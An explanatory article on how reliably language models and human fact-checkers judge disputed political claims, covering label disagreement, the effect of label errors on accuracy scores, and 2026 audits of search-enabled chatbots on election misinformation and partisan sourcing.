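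The home pages made surprisingly little difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.86 with the page and 0.78 with only the address, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had 0.79 and 0.77. The models seem to have relied mostly on what they had already learned about an outlet. Their explanations often cited words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" as reasons for calling a site unreliable. A model that treats political content as a warning sign will do worst on political news, which is where a debunking system most needs it.

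Wenzel Neves and colleagues give a more favourable account. Their three models' ratings of American outlets had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 with the experts' ratings, and also agreed more with Democrats than with Republicans. The team argues that the apparent left-wing bias could come from the models following the experts, whose ratings are closer to those of Democrats. This is plausible for their data, but it doesn't explain Yang and Menczer's result, which measures how far the models depart from the experts. The high correlations may come partly from remembered ratings, since the outlets were well known and Media Bias/Fact Check sometimes appeared in two of the models' reasoning.

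All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones probably confuse fewer websites, but Yang and Menczer found that larger models in the same family were not consistently more accurate or less biased.

They also tried to imitate a politically mixed panel by telling each model to answer as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. The Republican role made every model favour right-leaning outlets, and the Democratic role made all but one favour left-leaning ones. Averaging the roles was usually more accurate than using either partisan role alone, but hardly better than using the Independent role. Real Democrats and Republicans bring different knowledge to the task, but a model has the same gaps in its knowledge whichever role it plays.

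## Who decides what is true when the facts themselves are disputed?

Professional fact-checkers, members of the public and annotators hired by researchers supply the truth labels that debunking systems learn from. Fact-checkers usually agree about outright falsehoods but less often about claims that are partly true, and they seldom choose the same claims to check. Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of even a good system, so they could account for some of the apparent decline on divided topics.

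### Where the labels come from

Most datasets of political claims copy their labels from fact-checking websites. Liar, a well-known example, contains 12,836 statements with PolitiFact's ratings, which are true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) summarises the definitions. A half-true statement is partly accurate but leaves out something important, while a mostly false one contains a little truth but ignores critical facts. "Pants on fire" means that a claim is ridiculous as well as inaccurate, so a claim with this rating is no less accurate than one rated "false".

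Other sites use different scales. Guo and colleagues describe MultiFC, a collection of 36,534 claims from sites whose scales have from 2 to 27 labels. Its creators left the scales as they were because matching them was too difficult. Another team simplified its labels by merging "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into "not enough information". This puts a claim with good evidence on both sides in the same class as a claim with no evidence.

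Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the claims themselves. For FEVER, annotators made 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and other Wikipedia sentences support or refute them. The right answer is seldom in dispute, but the claims don't resemble election rumours. Crowd workers can label real rumours cheaply, but the early Twitter studies found that they lean towards "true".

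The supply of professional verdicts is shrinking. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from 464 in 2024. More than 30 closed in 2025 and only 10 opened. Meta also cut back its partnerships with fact-checkers that year (Gonzalez, da Cunha Mota and Stremlau, 2026). Debunking systems will therefore have fewer new labels to learn from.

### One statistic, four answers

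One disputed statistic is Trump's claim that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden "brought back nothing". The official series gives two answers for each president, depending on which months are included.

| President | Months counted | Change in manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Whole presidency | Net loss |
| Obama | From the start of the recovery | +916,000 |
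| Trump | Up to the pandemic | About +450,000 |
| Trump | Up to the debate in September 2020 | Net loss |

Trump's 700,000 is too high on either count, so the first half of his claim is false. The second half is harder to judge because "brought back" could mean a net gain over a whole presidency, which Obama did not have, or jobs added after a slump, of which he had 916,000. PolitiFact thought it fairest to count from the start of the recovery, provided that one also leaves out Trump's pandemic losses. That seems reasonable, since neither president caused the slump he faced, but it is a judgement about fairness that one cannot settle from the job figures.

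A single rating hides all of this. Guo and colleagues point out that statements with labels such as "half true" often contain several claims, some true and some false, and suggest splitting them before labelling. Splitting would work well for the 700,000 figure, but it would not help with "brought back nothing", which is a single claim with two meanings. Nor would it help with statements that are true but misleading, such as their example of someone who says "I have never lost a game of chess" but has never played.

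### The dispute over fact-checking

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that this kind of problem undermines fact-checking in general. They objected that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and rate predictions before anyone can know whether they will come true. In their view, both habits come from assuming that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who believes this will treat a politician's different interpretation as a lie.

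Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and generalised from anecdotes. Amazeen presented a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts. If the facts were as open to interpretation as Uscinski and Butler claimed, independent organisations should have disagreed more often. Amazeen also argued that some political deception is unambiguous, and that fact-checking is useful as long as such deception continues.

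In his rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He also separated verifiable facts from claims about the future and contestable claims about causes. Trump's claim combines a number of jobs, which can be checked against records, with a contestable claim that a president "brought back" those jobs.

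Fact-checkers' working methods give them a partial defence. According to *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (2019), most of them try to stick to specific factual statements, rely on official or academic data, and publish their evidence so that readers can repeat the analysis. *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017), an ethnographic study of fact-checkers, also defends their methods against the claim that political debate is too value-laden to check. A reader who prefers a different baseline for the job figures can see which one PolitiFact used and why. But most datasets keep the rating and discard the explanation, so software trained on them learns only that the claim is "false".

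### How often fact-checkers agree

How much fact-checkers appear to agree depends heavily on how researchers compare their rating scales. Amazeen's work on television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, which makes agreement more likely. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, kept the degrees apart when comparing PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios". The two organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the range of "half true" or "mostly false". Of the 77 claims that both had checked, 49 received equivalent ratings and 22 received similar ones.

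An early version of Lim's study made headlines by reporting that 14 of 70 claims had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's website, explained that there were none. Lim had converted both scales to five points and divided each into a true half and a false half, so a claim that PolitiFact called "half true" and the *Post* gave three Pinocchios counted as a contradiction, although the ratings were adjacent. Converting PolitiFact's ratings into "true" and "false" to train a classifier creates the same problem, because the dividing line falls where fact-checkers agree least.

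*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* confirms this pattern for Trump's first presidency. When the *Post* and PolitiFact both rated the severity of a false or misleading statement, their ratings had a correlation of 0.45. They agreed almost perfectly on claims PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the *Post*'s ratings of claims PolitiFact rated "half true" looked nearly random. The *Post* gave Trump's boast about winning environmental awards four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

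Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were false at all, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the *Post*'s database contained only false and misleading statements. If the *Post* had judged one of PolitiFact's false claims to be true, the claim would have been missing from the database. A separate comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org avoids this problem but is small. Of 100 randomly chosen PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of those statements was true.

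The largest comparison is Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They used software to match 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between 2016 and August 2022. Snopes had 749 claims that matched one of PolitiFact's, and 521 of these (69.6 per cent) had identical ratings. The researchers read the other 228 pairs to find out why they differed:

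| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra labels, such as "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One organisation checked earlier, when the claim was still unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The one contradiction came from an ambiguous word. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written in 2014 that "anyone" caught up in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim mostly false.

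One contradiction in 749 is a good record, but it depends on counting differences of focus as agreement. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 per cent pay rise "false", because their salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it "mostly false", because their office budgets had gone up. The difference is small, but deciding which part of a claim matters is the kind of interpretation that concerned Uscinski and Butler. If the 59 pairs that differed in focus count as disagreements, the rate rises to 60 of the 692 claims that really matched, or about 9 per cent.

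Unlike these studies, *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) selected claims because the public was divided over them. It compared three fact-checking organisations on climate change, racism and the national debt. The organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. The disagreement over the debt fits Uscinski's distinction, since the question is partly about causes and the future, but it is only one subject.

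Amazeen seems right about clear falsehoods, and Uscinski and Butler seem right about half-truths and claims about causes. Uscinski's point about shared bias is harder to test, because organisations that make the same mistakes will agree just as often as organisations that are all correct. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* reports one of the few checks that did not rely on existing verdicts, in which four researchers investigated ten of the statements themselves. All four agreed on eight statements, three agreed on the other two, and their results supported the published verdicts. That is mildly reassuring, although academics may share journalists' blind spots.

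### Which claims get checked

Fact-checkers differ more over what to check than over what is true. In Lim's study, PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks of the 2016 presidential candidates and the *Washington Post* 325. They had 77 claims in common, which was 7 per cent of PolitiFact's checks and 24 per cent of the *Post*'s. The overlap was much greater for Trump's presidency, when the *Post* tried to record every false or misleading statement he made and reached 30,573. Still, the *Post*'s list was missing 22.6 per cent of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Statements rated half true were the most likely to be missing, at 35 per cent.

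Fact-checkers' choices about which claims to check affect what software learns. Lee and colleagues found that 28.7 per cent of Snopes's articles rated a claim true or mostly true, compared with 11 per cent of PolitiFact's. PolitiFact concentrates on claims that sound doubtful, so a classifier trained on its articles could be right about 89 per cent of them by answering "not true" every time. It would be wrong about most of the ordinary, accurate statements that PolitiFact never checks.

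The way fact-checkers select statements can also create an apparent difference between parties. In 2011 the political scientist Eric Ostermeier reported that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones. Republicans may have made more false statements, or PolitiFact may have chosen more of their doubtful ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. A model that learns to associate Republican speakers with false claims will match PolitiFact's verdicts more often in either case, but in the second it will have learned a pattern created by how editors chose statements to check.

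### Asking the public

Politically balanced crowds might produce labels that both sides could accept. Allen and colleagues (2021) compared such crowds with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another.

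This was not a very high standard. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, uses the same study to criticise fact-checkers, because the three professionals were unanimous on only 49.3 per cent of the articles. Their score on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

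Kappa can be low even when two people usually agree. If each calls 90 per cent of claims false, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Even if they agree on 91 per cent, kappa is only 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The professionals in Allen's study did disagree often, however, so the criticism is fair.

They probably disagreed so much more than Snopes and PolitiFact because the articles were harder to judge. An article can contain many claims, and an algorithm had chosen these articles. Fact-checking organisations choose their own claims and can pass over those they don't expect to settle. If that is the reason, agreement between published fact-checks overstates how well professionals would agree on whatever is spreading.

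Crowds did worse on breaking news. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel and colleagues (2021) asked ordinary people and professional fact-checkers to judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication, and collected 12,883 judgements from the public. Neither simple majorities nor machine-learning models trained on the public's answers performed as well as the professionals. Both methods worked best when they used only answers from people who knew a lot about politics. Judging stories this soon after publication is closer to judging a new rumour, so crowd labels made in the first few days deserve less trust than Allen's result suggests.

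Raters' politics also affected the results. In Allen's study, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers. They may have judged the articles more accurately, or the fact-checkers may have shared their leanings, which was Uscinski's concern. Partisanship can also affect whether people think a statement is factual at all. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler (2024) reports that people were wrong more often than right when asked to tell statements of fact from statements of opinion. The more they disliked the other party, the more they saw their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions.

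Balancing a panel reduces the effect of partisanship on its verdict but does not remove it. Suppose 70 per cent of party A's supporters and 20 per cent of party B's think the false rumour about Maple Street is true. On average, a panel of eight A supporters and two B supporters will give six votes out of ten for "true". A panel of five and five will give 4.5, a narrow majority for "false". That is correct, but replacing one panel member could reverse it. The label "false" also doesn't record that the vote was close or split by party. Community Notes makes more use of such splits when it chooses which corrections to show.

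### Labels that keep the disagreement

Some datasets have a separate category for claims with evidence on both sides. AVeriTeC, which Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos released in 2023, contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Its labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last would suit "Obama and Biden brought back nothing", because the answer depends on the starting month. A system that returns this label can show both figures without choosing one. Annotators still have to decide when a selective claim is misleading enough to count as refuted, so the category's boundaries are also disputed.

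Other datasets keep every annotator's answer. AmbiFC (Glockner et al., 2024) pairs claims with Wikipedia passages and records the distribution of annotators' judgements. Disagreement was strongly associated with how the claims were worded, such as whether they left out necessary details. The models that performed best learned to predict the whole distribution of answers.

Training on the spread mainly changes how confident a model becomes. Models usually learn by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy:

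penalty = −Σ qₖ ln(pₖ)

Here qₖ is the target for label k and pₖ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose three of five annotators say "refuted" and two say "supported". A majority label sets the targets at 1 for "refuted" and 0 for "supported", while a soft label sets them at 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives the penalty for two predictions.

| Model's probability of "refuted" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
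|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Although the claim divided the annotators, the model does better with the majority label by being almost certain about it, whereas its best prediction with the soft label is 0.60.

On polarised topics, soft labels can preserve the wrong kind of uncertainty. Annotators may disagree because a claim is ambiguous, because someone was careless, or because they favour different parties, and the soft label is the same in each case. If half of them believe the Maple Street rumour out of party loyalty, its soft label will be 0.5 true and 0.5 false, even though a delivery receipt shows it is false. The model will have learned that the public is divided, which is useful but is little evidence of what happened to the ballots.

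Annotators could instead answer separately what the claim means and whether the evidence supports it under each meaning. They could also record their own politics. If they disagreed about the meaning, the claim may need two answers, as with the job figures. If they agreed about the meaning but split by party over the evidence, somebody would need to look for a document that settles the question. This would take more work than assigning a single label, so it makes most sense for claims on which a first round of annotators disagrees.

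### How label errors change the score

Even if a system performs equally well on every topic, its measured accuracy will fall where the labels are less reliable. Suppose there are only two classes, true and false. The system is right with probability a, the labels are right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The system matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

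If a system is right 90 per cent of the time and 97 per cent of the labels are correct, its measured accuracy is 0.873 + 0.003, or about 88 per cent. If only 85 per cent of the labels are correct, its measured accuracy is 0.765 + 0.015, or 78 per cent. That is a fall of nearly ten points, although the system is no worse. The next table adds a weaker system.

| Labels correct | Measured accuracy of a 90% system | Measured accuracy of a 70% system |
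|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 97% | 87.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 78.0% | 64.0% |

Poor labels lower the scores of better systems more, which makes systems look more alike. A real gap of 20 points between two systems shrinks to 14 when 85 per cent of the labels are correct.

If the accuracy of the labels is known, the formula can be reversed:

a = (measured accuracy + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Suppose 97 per cent of labels are correct on undivided topics and 85 per cent on divided ones. If a system's measured accuracy is 88 per cent on undivided topics and 70 per cent on divided ones, its real accuracy is 90.4 per cent and 78.6 per cent respectively. About 12 points of the 18-point measured fall are therefore real, and incorrect labels account for the rest.

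Researchers have to estimate q, usually from how often labellers agree. Two independent labellers who are each right with probability q will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Snopes and PolitiFact had consistent true-or-false verdicts on 74.2 per cent of the claims they both checked, which would imply that only 85 per cent of labels are correct. When Lee and colleagues examined the differences, they found only one real contradiction. Counting only that one as a disagreement would imply that more than 99 per cent of labels are correct. The correct figure probably lies between these, but the choice of value can determine whether a measured decline looks real. If fact-checkers share biases, as Uscinski suggested, even frequent agreement would overstate their accuracy.

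The calculation also changes if the system makes the same mistakes as the labels. Take 100 claims, with 15 wrong labels and 10 wrong answers from the system:

| Overlap between the errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| As much as chance would produce | 78% |
| All 10 of the system's errors are on wrongly labelled claims | 95% |

The system is right 90 per cent of the time in every row. In the last row its score is too high, because each of its mistakes counts as a correct answer. A worse system that copied all 15 label errors would score 100 per cent.

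When a system learns from one organisation's verdicts and researchers then test it on other verdicts from the same organisation, the system and the test labels are likely to share errors. Language models scored against PolitiFact could have the same problem, since their training data may include its articles. Poor labels can therefore hide a real decline in performance on divided topics as well as exaggerate one.

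## Do language models with web search check political claims reliably?

Chatbots that search the web now reject most well-known false claims about politics. They are less reliable on vague suspicions, recently changed rules and stories too new for anyone to have checked. Partisan websites also appear in many of their answers. People already use chatbots to check political claims. In a poll described in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, 43 per cent of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to check claims.

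### From claim to verdict

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot on election afternoon whether Maple Street has run out of ballots and is sending people home. The software typically goes through five steps:

1. It splits the claim into parts that could be true or false separately, here that the ballots ran out and that officials turned voters away.
2. It writes search queries, such as "Maple Street school ballots".
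3. It fetches some of the pages that the search finds, a step called retrieval.
4. It compares the text of those pages with each part of the claim.
5. It combines the results into a verdict, usually with links.

The user may see none of this, and some chatbots skip the search and answer from what they learned in training.

Political division can affect the result at several points. The model was trained on text in which the two parties describe elections very differently, so its answers may already lean towards finding fraud or towards treating allegations of fraud as false. A question such as "Why is the county turning our voters away?" assumes the rumour is true, and a search that reuses those words will mostly find pages by people who believe it. If the model then gives more weight to the county's statement than to an activist's blog, it will probably be right, but its answer will also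 support an office that half the town distrusts.

### Matching PolitiFact's verdicts

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (November 2025), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues compared how much memory, reasoning, search and supplied evidence contribute to fact-checking. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated since 2007, and told the models who had made each claim. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information".

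With no search or other help, standard models had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average, though one of Google's scored slightly lower. Search added 0.50 to the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.35 to that of the smaller GPT-4o mini, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with it. One of the Gemini models cited a web page in 14 of its roughly 6,100 answers and the other in none, so they were probably making little use of what they found. The paper describes the overall gain from search as moderate, but this combines a large gain for OpenAI's models with a loss for Google's.

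The researchers then built their own collection of 24,451 short summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the three, six or nine most similar to each claim. Macro F1 rose by 233 per cent on average. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best set-up reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

The summaries given to the models all ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was among the top three 96 per cent of the time, so a model could usually succeed by finding it and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. But their result only shows that models can recognise a relevant fact check and use its verdict, which is useful. A test of reasoning would need summaries with the verdict removed. GPT-4o with search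 could take a similar short cut, since 46 per cent of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim.

The low scores exaggerate the models' weakness. A model that answers "mostly false" when PolitiFact's rating is "false" gets no more credit than one that answers "true", although fact-checkers often differ by one step. The paper cites an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70 per cent of PolitiFact's verdicts when researchers reduced them to true and false. On the full scale, it matched 10 per cent of the "true" ratings and 47 per cent of the "mostly true" ones.

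All of these scores measure agreement with one organisation, including any mistakes or biases it has. The prompts also named the speaker, so a model could have guessed partly from that person's party or reputation. The models are also out of date. The Gemini models hardly ever cited a page, but a newer version cited more sources than any of its five rivals in a test from June 2026.

### Current models on false claims

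The clearest picture of recent models comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation. They asked the free versions of six models, with web search available, about ten American states. Five questions per state treated a false or misleading claim about elections as true. In English, the models refuted the claim 91 per cent of the time and affirmed it in only 4 of 300 answers. Most of the rest were ambiguous.

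The models did best on specific allegations about past elections, which journalists had checked many times. They did worse on broader suspicions about voting machines, non-citizens voting and "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's postal ballots. On one question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models did worse on broad suspicions because they rely heavily on published fact checks, and journalists find vague claims harder to debunk. They warn that the results may not extend to new or very local rumours, which would include the one about Maple Street.

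The researchers also asked 15 ordinary questions per state about how to vote. Only 71 per cent of the English answers were accurate and complete, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. The table shows the results for English.

| Model | Voting questions answered accurately and completely | False claims given an ambiguous answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 4% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 18% |
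| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 4% or less |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 4% or less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 4% or less |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 22% |

Many errors came from laws that had changed. Until a court ended the practice in 2025, Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot because the voter had left the date off the envelope. All six models still gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both. Nobody had tried to mislead them, and the old rule probably appeared on more pages. A model that relies on the old rule could also wrongly confirm a rumour that a county is lawfully throwing out undated ballots.

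A much larger study found a similar error rate. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers that researchers collected from seven AI products during the midterm campaign. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate in October. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

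Newer falsehoods seem to be harder for chatbots to debunk. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each story and put both to six chatbots in July. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time.

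The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines, which failed more often because the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. So a voter who distrusts chatbots and searches the web instead may be no better off. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

The drop from 91 per cent to about 75 fits the idea that newer claims are harder to check, but the two tests used different subjects and scoring rules, and fifteen stories is a small sample. The examples NPR describes concern Ukraine, France and Taiwan, so they may be a poor guide to rumours that divide American voters.

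A larger weakness of both tests is that they used only false or misleading claims, so a program that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. If a checker rejects 91 per cent of false rumours and 20 per cent of true ones, and half the rumours it receives are true, then 18 per cent of the rumours it rejects will be true (0.20 / (0.91 + 0.20)). That figure would matter to a voter whom officials really had sent home, but researchers cannot calculate it from either test.

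Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. Nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. This error rate is compatible with getting most verdicts right, because a long answer contains many facts. If an answer contains 20 facts and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. One wrong detail can still matter, however, if it is a polling place's closing time.

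Answers also change from day to day, which de la Fuente and colleagues could not measure because they asked each question only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions, but some presented old information as current, and in a handful of cases a model's answers were clearly inconsistent.

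### Which sources chatbots cite

Several audits from the autumn of 2026 found partisan websites among chatbots' sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. At least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper was cited in 48.2 per cent of the answers, and only one answer included a warning that a site was partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that warn people about unreliable sources, so it benefits commercially from findings like this.

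Websites posing as local news promote candidates from both parties. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR investigation, reports that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. When NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann, and its source code labelled them as news articles. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, cited the network.

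One man on the right used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a site meant to influence how chatbots answer election questions. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief when the *Post* repeated the tests.

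De la Fuente and colleagues, by contrast, found no tendency to cite partisan sites. On average, 60 per cent of the links in answers to their ordinary voting questions went to government pages and 25 per cent to civic nonprofits. Timing may explain some of the difference, since they ran their test in June, but the type of question probably matters more. Election offices publish the rules and deadlines for voting. No official page lists the candidates who care most about affordability, so a partisan site may be the only one that seems to answer directly. A new rumour about a polling station is more like the affordability question.

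It is less clear how often a poor source leads to a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in the June test, yet 95 per cent of GPT-5.5's links on voting questions went to government pages, compared with 38 per cent of Gemini's. But NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or Claude may have cited them because few reliable pages existed, which would itself make the falsehood harder to debunk.

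Even a good link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about one in nine factual claims, according to NPR.

Nearly 99 per cent of the citations in DeVerna's study went to outlets that NewsGuard considers generally credible, but the citations leaned left overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. The search software might favour left-leaning outlets, or outlets that check political claims carefully might tend to have left-leaning audiences. The citations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a conservative reader may distrust the answer in either case.

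### Opinions, slant and unequal accuracy

People who call a chatbot politically biased may mean that its answers express political opinions, select arguments favouring one side, or contain more mistakes about claims that help one side. A model can have one of these faults without the others. Its answers might express a preference for party A and still correctly reject a false rumour that helps A. Its answers about ballot shortages might be accurate but mention only those in party B's strongholds.

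There is plenty of evidence that models express opinions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, and the models nearly always took a side. All nine sided with Ukraine over Russia's invasion. Only DeepSeek defended China's treatment of minorities. Changing the language of the question was the most effective way to change the answer, and models tended to favour the country whose language the researchers used.

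However, a model's measured opinions depend heavily on the test. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared formulaic questions, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with more natural ones written by another AI model. The same model appeared to lean differently under the two methods, even with the same topic and the same apparent user politics. The formulaic questions exaggerated its leaning most clearly when they were supposed to be neutral.

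Forum AI's study is the main recent evidence on slant. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that experts judged nearly a quarter of all the answers to be politically slanted. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. An answer can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. Slant matters most for claims that depend on interpretation, such as the dispute over manufacturing jobs, where the choice of starting month could favour either president.

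Unequal accuracy would damage a fact-checker the most, and it is the hardest of the three to assess. In *From Pretraining Data to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues gave small language models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then taught them to detect misinformation. The left-leaning models were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning sources and missed more from left-leaning ones, while the right-leaning models did the opposite. This showed that political training data can cause unequal accuracy, but the models were far weaker than today's chatbots and could not search the web.

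The 2026 tests can't show whether current chatbots have the same problem. De la Fuente and colleagues asked about non-citizens voting, tampering with voter rolls, ballot drop boxes and postal-vote fraud, suspicions that Republicans have raised much more often than Democrats in recent elections. The 91 per cent refutation rate therefore mostly measures how chatbots handle false claims that help one party. A fair comparison would need true and false claims that help each side and that fact-checkers have covered about equally well. Otherwise a model could seem biased only because journalists had debunked more of one party's rumours.

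The closest recent evidence concerns countries. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53 per cent of the time. The chatbots in NPR's test failed about a quarter of the time, but on a different set of claims. DeepSeek's Chinese model refuted the great majority of the false claims about American elections. A model that is unreliable on one government's claims may therefore do well on disputes in which that government has no stake.

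### Before anyone has checked the claim

A breaking rumour is harder to check than an old claim because the first pages a search finds are often copies of the rumour. The Maple Street post appears at 2:10 p.m. At 2:30, before the county has published anything, a chatbot might find the post, three accounts repeating it and a partisan site that has turned it into an article.

Suppose one independent report would multiply the odds that the rumour is true by 3. If the chatbot treats the five pages as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243. Since all five come from one post, the right figure is still 3. Truth-discovery software makes the same mistake with accounts that copy one another, but the copying is harder to spot in search results because an article doesn't look like a repost.

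The lack of a denial is also easy to misread. Suppose officials never deny a true rumour, and have publicly denied 10 per cent of false ones within 20 minutes and 80 per cent within two hours. Finding no denial after 20 minutes multiplies the odds that the rumour is true by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. After two hours, it multiplies them by 1/0.2, or 5. To interpret a missing denial, a chatbot therefore needs information on when the rumour began and how quickly those officials usually respond.

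Political division makes the early period worse because committed supporters can publish before officials have established the facts. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper described by NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Images have the same problem. The Independent reported that after a stabbing on a train at Huntingdon in England, Google Lens's AI overview linked a video of a confrontation to the attack, although the clip was almost certainly AI-generated.

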